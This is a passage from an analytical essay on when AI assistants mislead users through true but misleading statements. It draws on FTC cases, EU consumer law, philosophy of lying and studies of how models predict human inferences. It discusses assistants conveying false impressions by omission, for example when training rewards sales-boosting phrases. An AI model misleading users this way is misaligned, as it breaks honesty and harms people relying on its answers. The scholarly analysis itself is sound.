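This is an effect on what readers actually believe, and it reveals a kind of misleading answer that checking each sentence could easily miss. If a model is only 60% confident but writes a fluent explanation with no sign of doubt, a reader may come away nearly certain. The explanation can mislead the reader about the model's confidence even when the answer is right. Evans and colleagues treat unjustified confidence as a fault, so they would penalise some of these answers, but evaluators could set the limit on acceptable confidence more easily if they knew how sure each wording makes people.

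Some people probably trust computers too much before they read a word, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. To separate the two causes, researchers can keep the answers the same and vary how the explanations express doubt. Any change in readers' confidence would then be due to the wording.

The randomised trial by Danry and colleagues came closer to measuring deception because it compared the effects of honest and deceptive explanations. These two studies show that a laboratory can apply a listener-uptake standard to real people when it has a fixed set of questions with known answers. Neither shows how to apply it to an open-ended conversation in which each customer asks about something different.

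The most sensible next step is probably to combine the methods. A few hundred people could rate how likely they think each of several facts is, before and after talking to a shopping assistant. A control group could answer the same questions before and after a neutral conversation, since the questions alone can suggest a claim, as in the memory experiments. Researchers could then have a language model guess these ratings from the transcripts and compare its guesses with people's answers for each fact. The comparison would show whether the model often mistook what customers wanted for what they believed, as it seems to have done with the patient who disliked exercise. If the guesses were close, a developer could use the model to score the other tens of thousands of conversations, at least for the same kind of product and customer.

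## Inferences nobody could foresee and audiences that differ

Even if researchers could measure exactly what every customer believed after talking to a shopping assistant, they would still have to decide which false beliefs to count against it. Someone will misunderstand almost any sentence. Suppose one person in a million takes "clinically studied" to mean that a clinic invented the remedy. If ten million people read the phrase, about ten will believe this. A small shop could truthfully say it never imagined that reading. A company whose model answers millions of questions can be nearly certain that someone will misread its common answers in some odd way, though it can't predict who or how.

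A sentence that reassures one patient may frighten another, even when both are reasonable. Anyone who judges honesty by what listeners infer therefore has to say which inferences the speaker should have foreseen and, when listeners disagree, whose inferences determine whether the speaker was honest.

### Danish pastry and the unsinkable swimmer

The FTC faced this problem in the case of Heinz Kirchner, a Californian who sold a swimming aid called Swim-Ezy by mail order. It was a thin rubber bladder that the swimmer wore under a bathing suit and inflated through a tube. His magazine advertisements called it "invisible", promised that it "makes anyone unsinkable", and claimed that poor swimmers would look like champions. A hearing examiner found all three claims deceptive, and Kirchner appealed to the Commissioners, whose opinion appears in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1963).

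The Commissioners cleared "invisible" even though anyone who took the word literally would have been wrong, because they thought few buyers would. Someone embarrassed about being unable to swim would take it to mean that other people at the pool wouldn't notice the device. The evidence against that claim was poor and came mainly from an instructor who thought two of his students looked bulgy wearing the device.

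The Commissioners added that an advertiser can't be liable for every misconception, however outlandish. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American bakery can still sell "Danish pastry". A claim doesn't become deceptive merely because "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience unreasonably misunderstands it. The FTC quoted this passage in its 1983 policy statement.

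The Commissioners treated "unsinkable" differently. People vary greatly in how well they float, and the bladder lifted the hips, so it might push a poor floater's face under if he trusted it in deep water. The Commissioners accepted that most readers would not expect to become expert swimmers overnight, but thought readers might still infer that the device let them take an expert's risks, such as swimming far from shore. They held Kirchner to that implied claim, which was more believable and more dangerous than the exaggeration that suggested it. They also criticised him for relying on his own and his family's experience of the device when a mistake could kill a customer.

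The Commissioners excused the misreading in the pastry example because it was rare and unreasonable, not because it was hard to foresee, since they foresaw it themselves. An AI company with enough users can foresee, at least statistically, that almost every misreading will happen to someone, so foreseeability alone would hardly limit its responsibility.

### Could the system have predicted the inference?

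The middle position's test of foresight comes from the rule against negligent falsehoods. It requires that AI systems of the time could have recognised both that a reasonable listener was likely to infer the claim and that the claim was unacceptably likely to be false. An assistant that has read only the manufacturer's page can't know that the migraine trial failed, but it can predict that a shopper will take "clinically studied" as good news and recognise that nothing on the page supports that inference.

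Some inferences can't be predicted. Suppose an assistant tells a customer that "the blue tablets" are gentler on the stomach, and nobody at the company knows that pharmacies in his town use that name for a different medicine. If he thinks the assistant means that medicine, his mistake is reasonable, but the middle position excuses the speaker because nobody could have foreseen it. It also excuses the speaker in the Danish pastry case, where the mistaken belief is foreseeable but unreasonable. Once the customer complains, however, the company can no longer say it didn't know, so in a product with many users a misreading rarely stays unforeseeable for long.

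How much developers should foresee depends on how well current models predict what people infer. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared how five models and people read indirect prompts. GPT-4o closely matched the distribution of human readings in all three classes of prompt, while the smaller models were less reliable. But the researchers wrote the prompts for the experiment. Understanding what a user implies is also a slightly different skill from predicting what she will infer from the model's words.

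More natural language is harder. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 examples of remarks that imply something. They asked models whether the implied claim was true, and had people rate how likely it was. The scores are the share of examples in which the implication came through:

| Source of the implicature | People | Best model |
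|---|---|---|
| "Some", implying "not all" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Newspaper articles | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Short invented dialogues | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Recorded conversations | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The recorded conversations are probably the closest of these to a long chat. In one, a speaker mentions living near a golf course, which implies that the family plays golf close to home. There were only 50 such examples, and the best model got 30 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in ten. Every other model in the comparison scored worse than chance. Newer models may do better.

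Even the good scores should be interpreted cautiously, because every example contained a genuine implicature, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored perfectly. The test can't measure how often a model would predict an inference that people don't draw.

Other experiments suggest that this happens. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation*, asked 285 people to interpret short replies. In one story, someone asks how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and a friend answers, "Alex sang a song." The expected interpretation is that the performance was dull. The researchers also asked people and GPT-3.5-turbo which of Grice's expectations each reply violated. The model flagged almost all of the expectations, while people flagged fewer.

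They also tested whether models could predict the distribution of people's answers, which an evaluator needs when listeners disagree. Having models check for a violated expectation and then propose interpretations improved the predictions overall, but gave GPT-4o no clear advantage over asking it directly.

Models can also exaggerate an inference that people do draw. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) looked at what "even" and "only" suggest about someone's ability. "Even Sam passed" makes Sam sound weak, and "only Sam passed" makes him sound strong. People's average ratings of ability were 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only", but a model's were 1.41 and 5.00. A developer who relied on that model would expect listeners to draw stronger inferences than they do. The strength of the human inference also varies with the wording, as *Evaluating Pragmatic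 Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. "Some" reliably suggests "not all", while "warm" suggests "not hot" less strongly.

The newest models seem fairly good at predicting what a misleading public message will suggest. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on claims that fact-checkers had investigated. In one example, a post gives accurate poverty figures for two American presidencies but encourages readers to credit Trump's policies for a fall and blame Biden's for a rise, without giving enough weight to the pandemic and temporary relief programmes. Given the claim and a little context, the models could often work out the likely interpretation, but they were much worse at identifying what made a message misleading.

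Predicting the false inference would be enough for a finding of negligence, but to fix the message, a developer would also need to know what caused the inference. Yi's "likely reader interpretations" are labels assigned to each message, and nobody measured what readers believed. Fact-checkers had already picked out the claims as worth checking, so the likely misreading may have been easier to spot than in an ordinary chat.

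On this evidence, a developer has no excuse for failing to foresee that "clinically studied" will sound like a recommendation. Missing a suggestion that builds up over a long, casual conversation is more excusable, though it will become less so if the duty grows with models' abilities. This seems fair, because a system that predicts listeners' inferences better can also mislead them more skilfully. But better prediction will also make ever rarer misreadings foreseeable, and developers can't reasonably be expected to prevent them all.

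### Subtracting what people already believed

Before blaming an answer for a false belief, an evaluator needs to know how many people would have held it anyway. Suppose 40 of 100 shoppers who read the assistant's answer think the remedy probably works. Some may have heard that from a friend, and others may assume that shops don't sell useless medicines. If 28 of 100 similar shoppers who read only a neutral sentence think the same, the answer accounts for about 12 of the 40.

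Researchers should assign shoppers to the two groups at random and ask both groups the same questions, since the questions alone can suggest a claim. They also need large groups. With 100 people in each, the 95% range for that difference of 12 runs from about −1 to 25, so the answer might have had no effect. With 1,000 in each, the range narrows to about 8 to 16. To have a good chance of detecting a misreading that adds just one percentage point, researchers would need roughly 32,000 in each, so companies will usually learn more about rare misreadings from complaints than from surveys.

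An evaluator who uses a language model in place of human readers should make the same subtraction. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues asked models about implied claims without showing them the remarks that implied them. On the examples with "some", Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still scored perfectly, possibly by relying on the general knowledge that few things apply to all places or people. The evaluator should therefore ask the model about the remedy with and without the assistant's answer, and count only the difference.

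### A misled fifth behind an unchanged average

A control group shows the net effect of an answer, which can conceal large effects in opposite directions. Suppose the assistant says, "It has been clinically studied for migraine relief, though more research is needed." A hundred shoppers ask about the remedy, and each starts with a credence of 0.30 that it works. Eighty take the caveat as a polite way of saying that the study was disappointing, and their credence drops to 0.20. The other 20 have had severe migraines for years and have tried everything else. To them the answer suggests a promising treatment that doctors haven't caught up with, and their credence rises to 0.70. The average is now:

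0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.30

The answer has misled a fifth of the shoppers, but an evaluator who compared their average credence with a control group's would conclude that it had no effect. If people buy the remedy once their credence passes 0.5, nobody would have bought it before the answer and 20 would buy it afterwards, all of them misled by the answer.

Averaging the shoppers' errors might not reveal this. If the remedy is useless, each shopper's error equals her credence, so the average error also stays at 0.30. Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Tarsney suggests, does better because it penalises large errors more heavily. If all the shoppers would settle on 0.05 under semi-ideal conditions, their average divergence rises from 0.20 to 0.27 nats.

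It would be clearer to report how many people ended up with a strong false belief, next to the same figure for the control group. Researchers could also ask each shopper beforehand how long she has had migraines and what she has tried, then compare the two groups separately for long-term sufferers and for everyone else. They would have to guess in advance which differences between shoppers matter, and a company's complaint records might help.

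### Whose reading decides

The simplest rule is to judge an answer by what the typical listener comes to believe. The typical shopper in this example became more sceptical, so the answer passes. The rule works well enough when everyone reads a sentence much the same way, but here it leaves out the people who were misled.

European Union law starts from a similar figure, the "average consumer". Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, this is a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, taking account of social, cultural and linguistic factors. National courts use their own judgement, rather than a statistical test, to decide how such a person would typically react. So a judge could decide that the average consumer would notice the missing trial result, even if a survey showed that most shoppers hadn't.

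The directive also protects vulnerable groups. Sometimes a practice is likely to distort the choices only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably foresee this, courts judge the practice by the average member of that group, even if the trader wasn't aiming at them. People with long and severe migraines might qualify, so the 20 shoppers could be protected although the other 80 were not misled. Twenty people who were misled because they read the answer in a hurry probably would not qualify.

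The American rule about a significant minority would cover the 20 even if they had nothing else in common, provided that their reading was reasonable. The FTC (1983) gave no figure for "significant", but a fifth would presumably be enough. The rule is harder to apply to smaller shares, because even one per cent of ten million customers is 100,000 people. An evaluator could sensibly accept a smaller share as significant when the harm is worse. In Kirchner's case, the Commissioners stressed that his customers might drown, though they did not state such a rule.

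When a message is aimed at a particular group, the FTC judges it by how a reasonable member of that group would take it. In Kirchner's case it noted that the truthfulness of advertising aimed at children depends on its effect on children. In 1983 it added the elderly and the terminally ill as examples, and observed that terminally ill people might be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. The rule can also help the speaker, because the FTC judges an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know. "Clinically studied" might be harmless in a medical journal whose readers would look up the study.

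The verdict on the migraine answer would depend on how narrowly the evaluator defined the group. If the shop was addressing people with migraines, its ordinary customer was one of the 80, and the answer passes. If it was addressing people whom other treatments had failed, the answer fails. The answer would also fail if the shop had advertised the remedy with the words "When nothing else works", because that advertisement addresses the narrower group.

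Tarsney's definition refers to the statement's own addressee, so the same sentence is deceptive when it reaches one of the 20 and not when it reaches one of the 80. This is attractive because each of the 20 has been misled, however well the others understood, and an average could hide that. But the definition depends on how a statement *tends* to affect the addressee's beliefs, and nobody can observe a tendency in one person reading a sentence once. In practice, an evaluator would have to judge by a very small group of people like her, and decide whether that meant people with migraines, people with her history of failed treatments, or people with her opinion of doctors.

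It would also make speakers responsible for inferences as unreasonable as the prejudiced man's about the bridge. A workable compromise is to ask what a reasonable person in the listener's position would infer, given what the speaker knew about her. This test would protect a significant minority of a public audience and any vulnerable group the speaker could identify, and in a private conversation it could protect one person.

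### What a private chat makes possible

Someone writing a product page can estimate that a fifth of its readers will be too hopeful, but can't tell which ones or give them a different page. An assistant in a private chat may know much more about its reader. If a shopper has just written that nothing has helped and she would try anything, the assistant has good reason to expect her to seize on a hopeful hint. Under the compromise, the assistant should not give her the hint, even if it wouldn't mislead most customers.

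American law already gives some weight to such knowledge. The FTC cited a land-sales case in which it had judged a seller's statements, including spoken ones, in light of the "sophistication and understanding" of the people who received them. It also cited the American Law Institute's summary of misrepresentation law, under which a fact can be material because the speaker knows that this particular recipient is likely to think it important. That rule is about which facts matter to the recipient rather than how she interprets words, but if a speaker may not exploit a preference he knows she has, it would be odd to let him exploit a misunderstanding he knows about.

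Unlike the author of a product page, the assistant can also ask the shopper, "Do you want to know whether it works, or how to take it?" Answering would take her a few seconds and would show which inference she was likely to draw.

These advantages come with drawbacks. To find out whether a customer is vulnerable, an assistant may have to collect details about her health, money or state of mind, and a seller could use the same details to choose the hint most likely to influence her. Customers may also reasonably object if two people who ask the same question about a medicine get different facts. An evaluator could expect the assistant to consider what a customer volunteers but not to find out more, and to give everyone the same important facts while varying only the explanation.

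Private chats also resemble publication more than they seem to. If an assistant gives ten million people the same sentence in separate conversations, each person sees only their own conversation, but the developer can study them all. The developer can therefore foresee that a fifth of those people will misread the sentence, even when nothing in a particular conversation hints at it.

### The cost of guarding against misreadings

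Preventing a misreading often means adding words that every reader has to read. If a warning takes five seconds to read and one reader in 10,000 needs it, readers will spend about 14 hours in total for each person it helps. That would be far too long for a note about where Danish pastry comes from, but clearly worthwhile for a warning that a swimming aid could push someone's face under water.

Extra words can also mislead people. Grice warned that listeners may assume a speaker had a particular reason for including information they didn't need. Tsvilodub and colleagues used this in another version of the talent-show story, where the friend replies that Alex "produced a series of sounds corresponding roughly to" the score of an aria. The expected interpretation is that Alex didn't sing very well. If a shop adds to its page about a hand cream that no study has linked it to liver damage, readers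 may start to worry that the cream harms the liver.

A caveat may also fail to remove the false inference. Listerine's maker routinely stated that the mouthwash could not absolutely prevent colds, but then promised fewer colds, and the FTC held that the statements had not corrected the message. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that people usually believe an implied claim less after the speaker takes it back. In the recorded conversations, belief fell in 92% of the examples for people and 84% for the best model. When the task was to recognise both the implication and its withdrawal, the best model scored 40%, compared with 72% for people. A model may therefore be poor at predicting whether a caveat it adds will work.

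If an assistant adds "more research is needed" to everything, customers also learn nothing from the phrase. Someone comparing the migraine remedy with a thoroughly tested painkiller would see the same caveat on both and might conclude that the evidence for them was equally doubtful. That inference would also be false, and easy to foresee.

So it is usually better to put the decisive fact in the main sentence and leave minor qualifications for later. The FTC has likewise accepted fine print for "a qualification of only limited relevance". In the migraine case, "One trial has tested it for migraine, and it found no benefit" is clearer and a word shorter than the answer about needing more research, and it would probably make both hopeful and sceptical shoppers less confident that the product works.

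Sometimes any wording will mislead someone. Suppose a vaccine causes a serious reaction in one person in 100,000. If the assistant leaves this out, some parents will infer that serious reactions never happen, but some anxious parents who are told about the reaction will conclude that the vaccine is more dangerous than the disease. Neither group is foolish, and an evaluator can't fairly blame the assistant for failing to prevent both mistakes, but can still ask whether another feasible answer would have misled fewer people, or misled them less seriously. Giving the vaccine's risk next to the disease's would probably have done so. In a chat, the assistant could then ask the parent which risk she thought was greater.

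## Who is responsible for a false inference: listener, system or developer

If the shopper with migraines complains, the shop can truthfully reply that its assistant never said the remedy works and that she reached that conclusion herself. Whether this excuses anyone depends on an old dispute about whether misleading people is less bad than lying to them, and on how much of that dispute still applies when no person chose the words.

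### The argument that listeners share the blame

According to one argument, a speaker who misleads a listener by saying only true things is less responsible for the listener's false belief than a liar would be. The listener infers the falsehood herself, so she bears part of the responsibility. Adults are responsible for the conclusions they draw, much as they are for what they do.

In *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating* (1997), as Barber describes it, the philosopher Jonathan Adler gave a more practical reason for treating hints leniently. Larry asks Mark where Laura is, not knowing that she and Mark have just separated, and Mark truthfully replies that she is away on business. Adler thinks such answers are useful because they spare people a choice between lying and revealing something painful. The shop can't use this defence. Mark is protecting his own privacy and Larry loses little,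 but the trial's result isn't private to the shop, and the shopper needs it to decide how to treat her migraines.

As Adler himself pointed out, listeners are obliged to assume that a speaker is being cooperative, and conversation would hardly work if they didn't. A shopper who took everything people told her literally would misunderstand most of it. This weakens the argument about shared responsibility, which depends on the listener being able to decline the inference easily. A human clerk who says "clinically studied" to hide the trial's result is relying on the shopper to make the usual assumption, so the clerk invites the inference even though the shopper draws it.

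The argument also treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that whatever share the listener takes reduces the speaker's. People don't usually think about wrongdoing this way. A householder who leaves the front door open has been careless, but the burglar is no less guilty. Jennifer Saul makes a similar point by comparing a careful victim with a reckless one. Barber objects that her comparison glosses over cases in which the audience is responsible for its own deception, such as the man who hears that a host is a charming philosopher and concludes that the host must be obnoxious. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help the shop, because the shopper relied only on the assumption that an answer answers the question, not on a prejudice like that man's.

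Leth (2022) argues in *Lying and Misleading in Context* that if speakers are responsible only for what they explicitly say, and hearers for whatever they infer, it becomes practically impossible to hold speakers responsible at all. He concludes that the distinction between lying and misleading is untenable. That seems too strong, since speakers would still be responsible for explicit false statements about prices or doses. But a shop could avoid responsibility by training its assistant to hint at false claims instead of stating them.

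### Whether the method of deceiving matters

Saul argued in 2012 that someone who has decided to deceive another person gains nothing morally by choosing her words carefully. As Barber reconstructs her argument, lying could be worse than misleading only if the two differed in outcome, motive or method. The outcome and motive can be the same, and Saul thinks the method is irrelevant. She points out that people judging violence ask whether it was self-defence, and care much less whether the attacker used a knife or a fist.

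Barber replies that method sometimes matters. Someone who wants a neighbour's bicycle should ask for it rather than take it at night, even if the neighbour would never miss it, because taking it violates a rule that ownership depends on. But Barber agrees with Saul that the choice between stating a falsehood and implying it is morally trivial, because both abuse the practice of communication.

Saul allows some exceptions, for example that lying under oath can be worse than merely deceiving under oath. Similarly, if a developer has publicly promised that its system avoids negligent falsehoods, a negligent falsehood might be worse than a misleading truth because only the falsehood breaks that promise. But the difference would come from the promise, and the developer could have promised to avoid misleading truths too.

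Barber also rejects an argument from trust that misleading is less blameworthy than lying. A speaker caught lying loses credibility both for what she states and for what she implies, while one caught misleading may lose it only for what she implies. Barber replies that everyone who kills with a Luger has killed with a gun, but not everyone who kills with a gun has used a Luger, and this does not make killing with other guns less terrible. He is right that the argument does not lessen the blame for misleading. The difference in credibility may still matter to users, because someone who discovers that an assistant misled her can question it further only if she can still trust its literal answers.

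### Why an implied claim is easier to deny

Misleading someone is usually safer than lying, even if it is just as wrong. Reboul contrasts Samuel Bronston, whose perjury conviction the Supreme Court reversed, with Jérôme Cahuzac, a French budget minister. In December 2012 Cahuzac told parliament that he had never had a foreign account. He had accounts in Switzerland, Singapore and the Isle of Man, and after such a flat denial he could not claim that anyone had misunderstood him.

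Reboul also discusses the psychologist Steven Pinker's example of a driver stopped for speeding. If the driver openly offers a bribe, an honest policeman will arrest him. If he only hints at one, a dishonest policeman can accept, and an honest one will have trouble proving that he offered one. A misleading speaker gains the same protection by leaving the crucial claim unstated, although the driver isn't deceiving anybody.

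People who deny an insinuation can also blame the audience for inferring it. In one of Barber's examples, Donald Trump wrote in 2017 that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand used to come to his office "begging" for campaign contributions "and would do anything for them". When a journalist said that many people saw sexual innuendo in this, Trump's spokesperson replied that it read that way "only if your mind is in the gutter". Barber thinks the insinuation was evident from the wording. If so, the spokesperson blamed readers for something Trump had implied.

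Experiments suggest that hinting reduces the penalty. Reboul describes a 2018 study by Mazzarella and colleagues in which participants punished speakers more, and trusted them less, for asserting false information than for implying it. Participants treated *presupposed* information, which a sentence takes for granted, much like an assertion. "People love how quickly it relieves migraine" presupposes that the remedy works, so the shop would struggle to deny conveying that.

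Reboul adds that people tend to favour conclusions they have reached themselves. She thinks this partly makes up for a claim being less persuasive when the speaker has not committed herself to it. If so, the listener's own reasoning, which supposedly reduces the speaker's responsibility, also helps the deception succeed.

### When ordinary people call a true statement a lie

People often call a deception a lie even when the speaker's statements are true. Wiegmann and Willemsen (2017), in *How the truth can make a great lie*, gave British participants short stories in which a speaker deceives someone with true statements. In one, a car salesman knows that his brother has wound back a car's mileage counter by 30,000 miles. When a customer asks whether the counter is accurate, he replies that it is "super accurate and only allows for a 0.1% tolerance". The counter does measure each new mile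 that accurately, but 78% of 103 people agreed that he had lied. In another story, the salesman says that his wife, his boss and his first love are all happy with the size of a car's boot, although all three are the same woman. Here, 80% said he had lied.

Participants were more lenient when the speaker avoided the question. In one scenario, Jane had coffee with her former fiancé, and her jealous partner asked what she did during her lunch break. When she described her lunch but left out the meeting, 65% of participants said she had lied, compared with 30% when she changed the subject. The difference was smaller in a scenario about a salesman (69% and 56%) and just short of statistical significance. So an assistant that openly declined to discuss whether a remedy works might seem more honest than one that gave a selective answer, although many people would still object.

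For these stories, participants could say only whether the speaker had lied. Some may have called it a lie just because they disapproved of the deception and had no other way to express that.

Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2021), in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, studied which implied falsehoods people count as lies. Their analysis covered 371 people, each of whom read 14 stories. Some read versions in which the speaker lied outright, some read versions in which the speaker told the whole truth, and 185 read versions with a deceptive implicature. In one of these, Robert wants to damage a rival, Ben, whose marriage is rumoured to be in trouble. Robert tells friends that he saw Ben "kissing a woman" in a hotel bar, knowing that the woman was Ben's wife.

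Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the speaker had lied. Outright lies scored close to 7 and truths close to 1. The 14 implicatures fell in between, with ten significantly above the midpoint of 4, three near it and one below it. Robert's remark averaged 5.05. Participants asked whether his statement was factually false gave an average of only 2.11, so the higher lie rating did not come from misjudging what he had literally said.

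The researchers asked five other questions about each story. To keep one answer from influencing another, they compared the lie ratings of 93 people with the other ratings of a separate group of 92. They calculated how closely each measure followed the lie ratings for individual participants.

| What participants rated | Correlation with lie ratings across the 14 stories | Average correlation within participants |
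|---|---|---|
| Whether the speaker committed himself to the implied claim | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Whether he suggested it | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| How likely the listeners were to believe it | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Whether the statement was factually false | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| How morally good his behaviour was | −0.58 | −0.55 |

Commitment matched the lie ratings most closely, which gives some support to commitment accounts of lying such as Viebahn's. The results give less support to a listener-uptake standard. If people thought of lying mainly as producing false beliefs, the probability that listeners would believe the implied claim should have matched the ratings better. But people may judge lying differently from honesty in general, and there were only 14 stories. The commitment question also spelled out the implied claim, which may have made it seem more definite than it would in conversation.

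Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people see a speaker as committed to an implicature when the reply would make no sense without it. For example, "I have to work" makes sense as a reply to a question about going to a party only if it implies that the speaker isn't going. They contrast this with a doctor whose dying patient asks how her son is. The doctor knows that the son has just died in an accident, but says, "I saw your son yesterday and he was fine." A doctor who hadn't heard about the accident could sensibly say the same thing, so the speaker is less committed to the implicature that the son is still fine.

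The migraine answer falls between these cases. The shopper asked a yes-or-no question, which makes "it has been clinically studied" sound like a yes. But a clerk who did not know the trial's result could give the same answer because it was the best one available. People would probably disagree about whether a clerk who knew the result had lied.

The experiments have had mixed results. Wiegmann and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Weissman and Terkourafi in which 20 people rated 15 deceptive implicatures, and the average rating was below the midpoint for all but four. Two other small studies found that people leaned towards calling such statements lies, but less firmly than they did for false assertions. The later experiment was much larger, but sample size may not explain the disagreement. Wiegmann and colleagues note that their own stories explained why the speaker chose the words, while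 Weissman and Terkourafi's did not make the motive explicit.

That difference matters for AI because a user who reads a misleading answer doesn't see a motive either. She might call the salesman a liar because she knows he wanted to hide the car's mileage, but hesitate to call a chatbot a liar for identical words. Even people who knew the motive often judged one case differently from another. In the 2021 experiment, 42% of those who read the deceptive implicatures strongly agreed that one speaker had lied and strongly disagreed that another had.

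### How much of the argument applies to an AI system

The strongest reason for holding users partly responsible is that they can question the system. Adler suggested an all-purpose final question, which Barber quotes: "To the best of your knowledge, are there any other relevant facts?" A customer might feel rude asking a human clerk this, but she can ask a chatbot as often as she likes. If she is about to spend a large sum and doesn't ask, she has been careless. But an assistant that can answer the question could also have volunteered the most important fact, and changing one assistant is easier than changing the habits of all its customers.

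The argument also works best between people who know roughly the same things. The shopper asked about the remedy because she didn't know whether it worked, and the assistant may have had access to the product file or the published trial. If a neurologist who had read the trial asked the same question, she would have more reason to notice what was missing, so it would be fairer to hold her responsible for a mistaken inference. A user should also take more care when she knows more than the system, as when she asks about a symptom only she can feel.

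Reboul mentions the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's view that speaker and hearer share responsibility for what the hearer learns. The speaker is responsible for making a reliable statement, and the hearer for having good reasons to accept it. This is better than treating responsibility as a fixed quantity, because one party's failure does not cancel the other's. On this view, a company that encourages trust weakens its case for blaming the user. If the shop calls its assistant an expert adviser and invites customers to rely on it, it has given them a reason to accept what the assistant tells them and cannot reasonably blame them for doing so.

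People also use a speaker's reputation to judge what they are told. A clerk who misleads customers may lose their trust, which gives her a reason to be honest. Evans and colleagues point out that an AI system need not care about its social standing, and may not exist long enough for its reputation to matter. A shop does care about its reputation, but a customer who never discovers the trial's result will not complain, and one who discovers it may not know which company built the assistant.

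An assistant's lack of a clear intention makes it more plausible to deny that it meant to mislead. A human clerk who says "I didn't mean that it works" may be lying about her own intention. If the assistant's developer says the same on its behalf, this might be true, since perhaps nothing in the system meant anything. Ignorance is also a more plausible excuse for an assistant. Bronston could hardly claim not to know about his own Swiss account, but an assistant might never have had access to the trial's result.

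If the assistant had no intention, it is harder to say that it invited the inference, as a scheming clerk would. Saul's comparison is also weaker, because a lying clerk and a misleading clerk have the same bad motive, and the assistant may have none. But that is no reason to blame the shopper, who reasoned as she would have with a human clerk and could not see what happened inside the model. If training rewarded the phrase because it increased sales, its effect on customers partly explains why the assistant used it, even if nobody planned that.

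### Three questions about the same answer

An evaluator should ask separately whether the answer was misleading, whether the system is to blame, and who must fix the problem. Much of the confusion about responsibility comes from treating these as one question.

Whether an answer was misleading depends on what it conveyed and on the facts. Under the reasonable-listener standard, the evaluator would also ask what the speaker should have foreseen, but would not need to decide who is to blame. For example, an answer given to a shopper may be misleading even if the shopper should have asked another question.

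Blaming the system is more difficult. People usually blame someone who understood what they were doing and could have done otherwise, and researchers dispute whether current AI systems understand anything in that sense. Blame also achieves little by itself, because a system has no money to pay a fine and may not mind disapproval. It is more useful to call the system faulty if it misleads people in ways that comparable systems avoid, because a developer can fix a fault without settling whether the system deserved blame.

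An evaluator deciding who must put things right can start with how Evans and colleagues propose to divide responsibility for negligent falsehoods between the *developer*, who builds the system, and the *principal*, who instructs it. They propose that the developer should bear the sanction if the system states a falsehood because the developer did not train it carefully enough to say true things, and that the principal should if the falsehood results from the principal's instructions. The division can also depend on any explicit agreement between the two.

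The same approach can cover foreseeable false implications. The developer is mainly responsible for the migraine answer if it trained the assistant to increase sales without checking what customers came to believe. The shop is mainly responsible if it told the assistant never to mention disappointing studies, though both may be responsible if the developer could easily have made the assistant refuse such an instruction. Evans and colleagues imagine systems that even the principal could not induce to lie, and a developer could try to make an assistant that also refuses instructions to mislead by the most obvious kinds of omission.

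If a manufacturer publishes a convincing but fraudulent report, and the assistant has good reason to rely on it, Evans and colleagues would not sanction the developer or the shop, because the resulting falsehood was probably not negligent. They would treat the shop differently if it had supplied the misleading information itself. So a shop that knew the trial had failed, but gave its assistant only the manufacturer's favorable product page, could not excuse itself by saying that the assistant didn't know about the failure.

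Evans and colleagues compare this with a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. She has not lied, but people might still say the company has. They think a standard based on truthfulness could hold the company accountable if the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood. This answer is attractive for AI products because one company may supply the model, another the product data and a third the instructions. It would be unfair to make the shopper work out which of them failed before she could get a correction.

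She may not be able to find out in any case. Evans and colleagues warn that outsiders may not know who deployed a system, or whether someone instructed it to lie or it did so by accident. This gives the deployer plausible deniability beyond what hinting already provides. They suggest recording what systems say, with the relevant context, so that evaluators can examine disputed statements. For implied claims, the record would need to include the conversation, the shop's instructions and the documents available to the assistant.

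The duty to correct a false impression should extend to parties who are not to blame for it. In the earlier example, nobody did anything wrong, because the customer misunderstood "the blue tablets" through a local name that nobody at the company knew. But once he complains, the shop should correct him and change the answer, since it can do so easily and other customers in his town cannot know about the problem. The shop is usually in the best position to offer a refund or contact buyers. If the same model misleads customers in thousands of shops, the developer is in a better position to prevent further cases.

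### Disclaimers and Walters v. OpenAI

Many companies try to limit their responsibility by warning users that AI systems make mistakes. A Georgia trial court considered such warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, holding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what the journalist knew. The journalist had not believed the accusation. The court also ruled against Walters because he had not shown the required fault or any recoverable damages.

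ChatGPT's statement about Walters was literally false. If it was also negligent, it would fail both a literal-content standard and the middle position, which bans negligent falsehoods. But it would pass a listener-uptake standard for the journalist, because it did not leave him with a false belief about Walters. The court instead used the reader's likely understanding to decide whether the output conveyed a factual accusation at all.

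The ruling does not show that a disclaimer would protect the shop in the migraine case. Walters was a third party complaining about his reputation, and the only person who read ChatGPT's statements about him had good reason to doubt them. The shopper is complaining about a belief she formed herself, on a subject she knew little about. Other courts also do not have to follow a Georgia trial court's ruling.

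More importantly, a general warning such as "This assistant may make mistakes" alerts the shopper to false statements, not to misleading omissions. If she checks whether anyone has clinically studied the remedy, she will find that someone has, which might even increase her confidence. A warning that the assistant may leave out unfavourable results would be more relevant, but a shop that knew enough to write it could have the assistant report those results.

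Users may also ignore warnings that appear everywhere. Evans and colleagues mention the long terms of service that almost all customers skip, and worry that AI systems could come to add caveats to every statement. If a court assumed that reasonable users read and believed every such warning, it could conclude that no reasonable user should rely on AI answers. Companies that advertise their assistants as dependable could then argue in court that users should not have relied on them.

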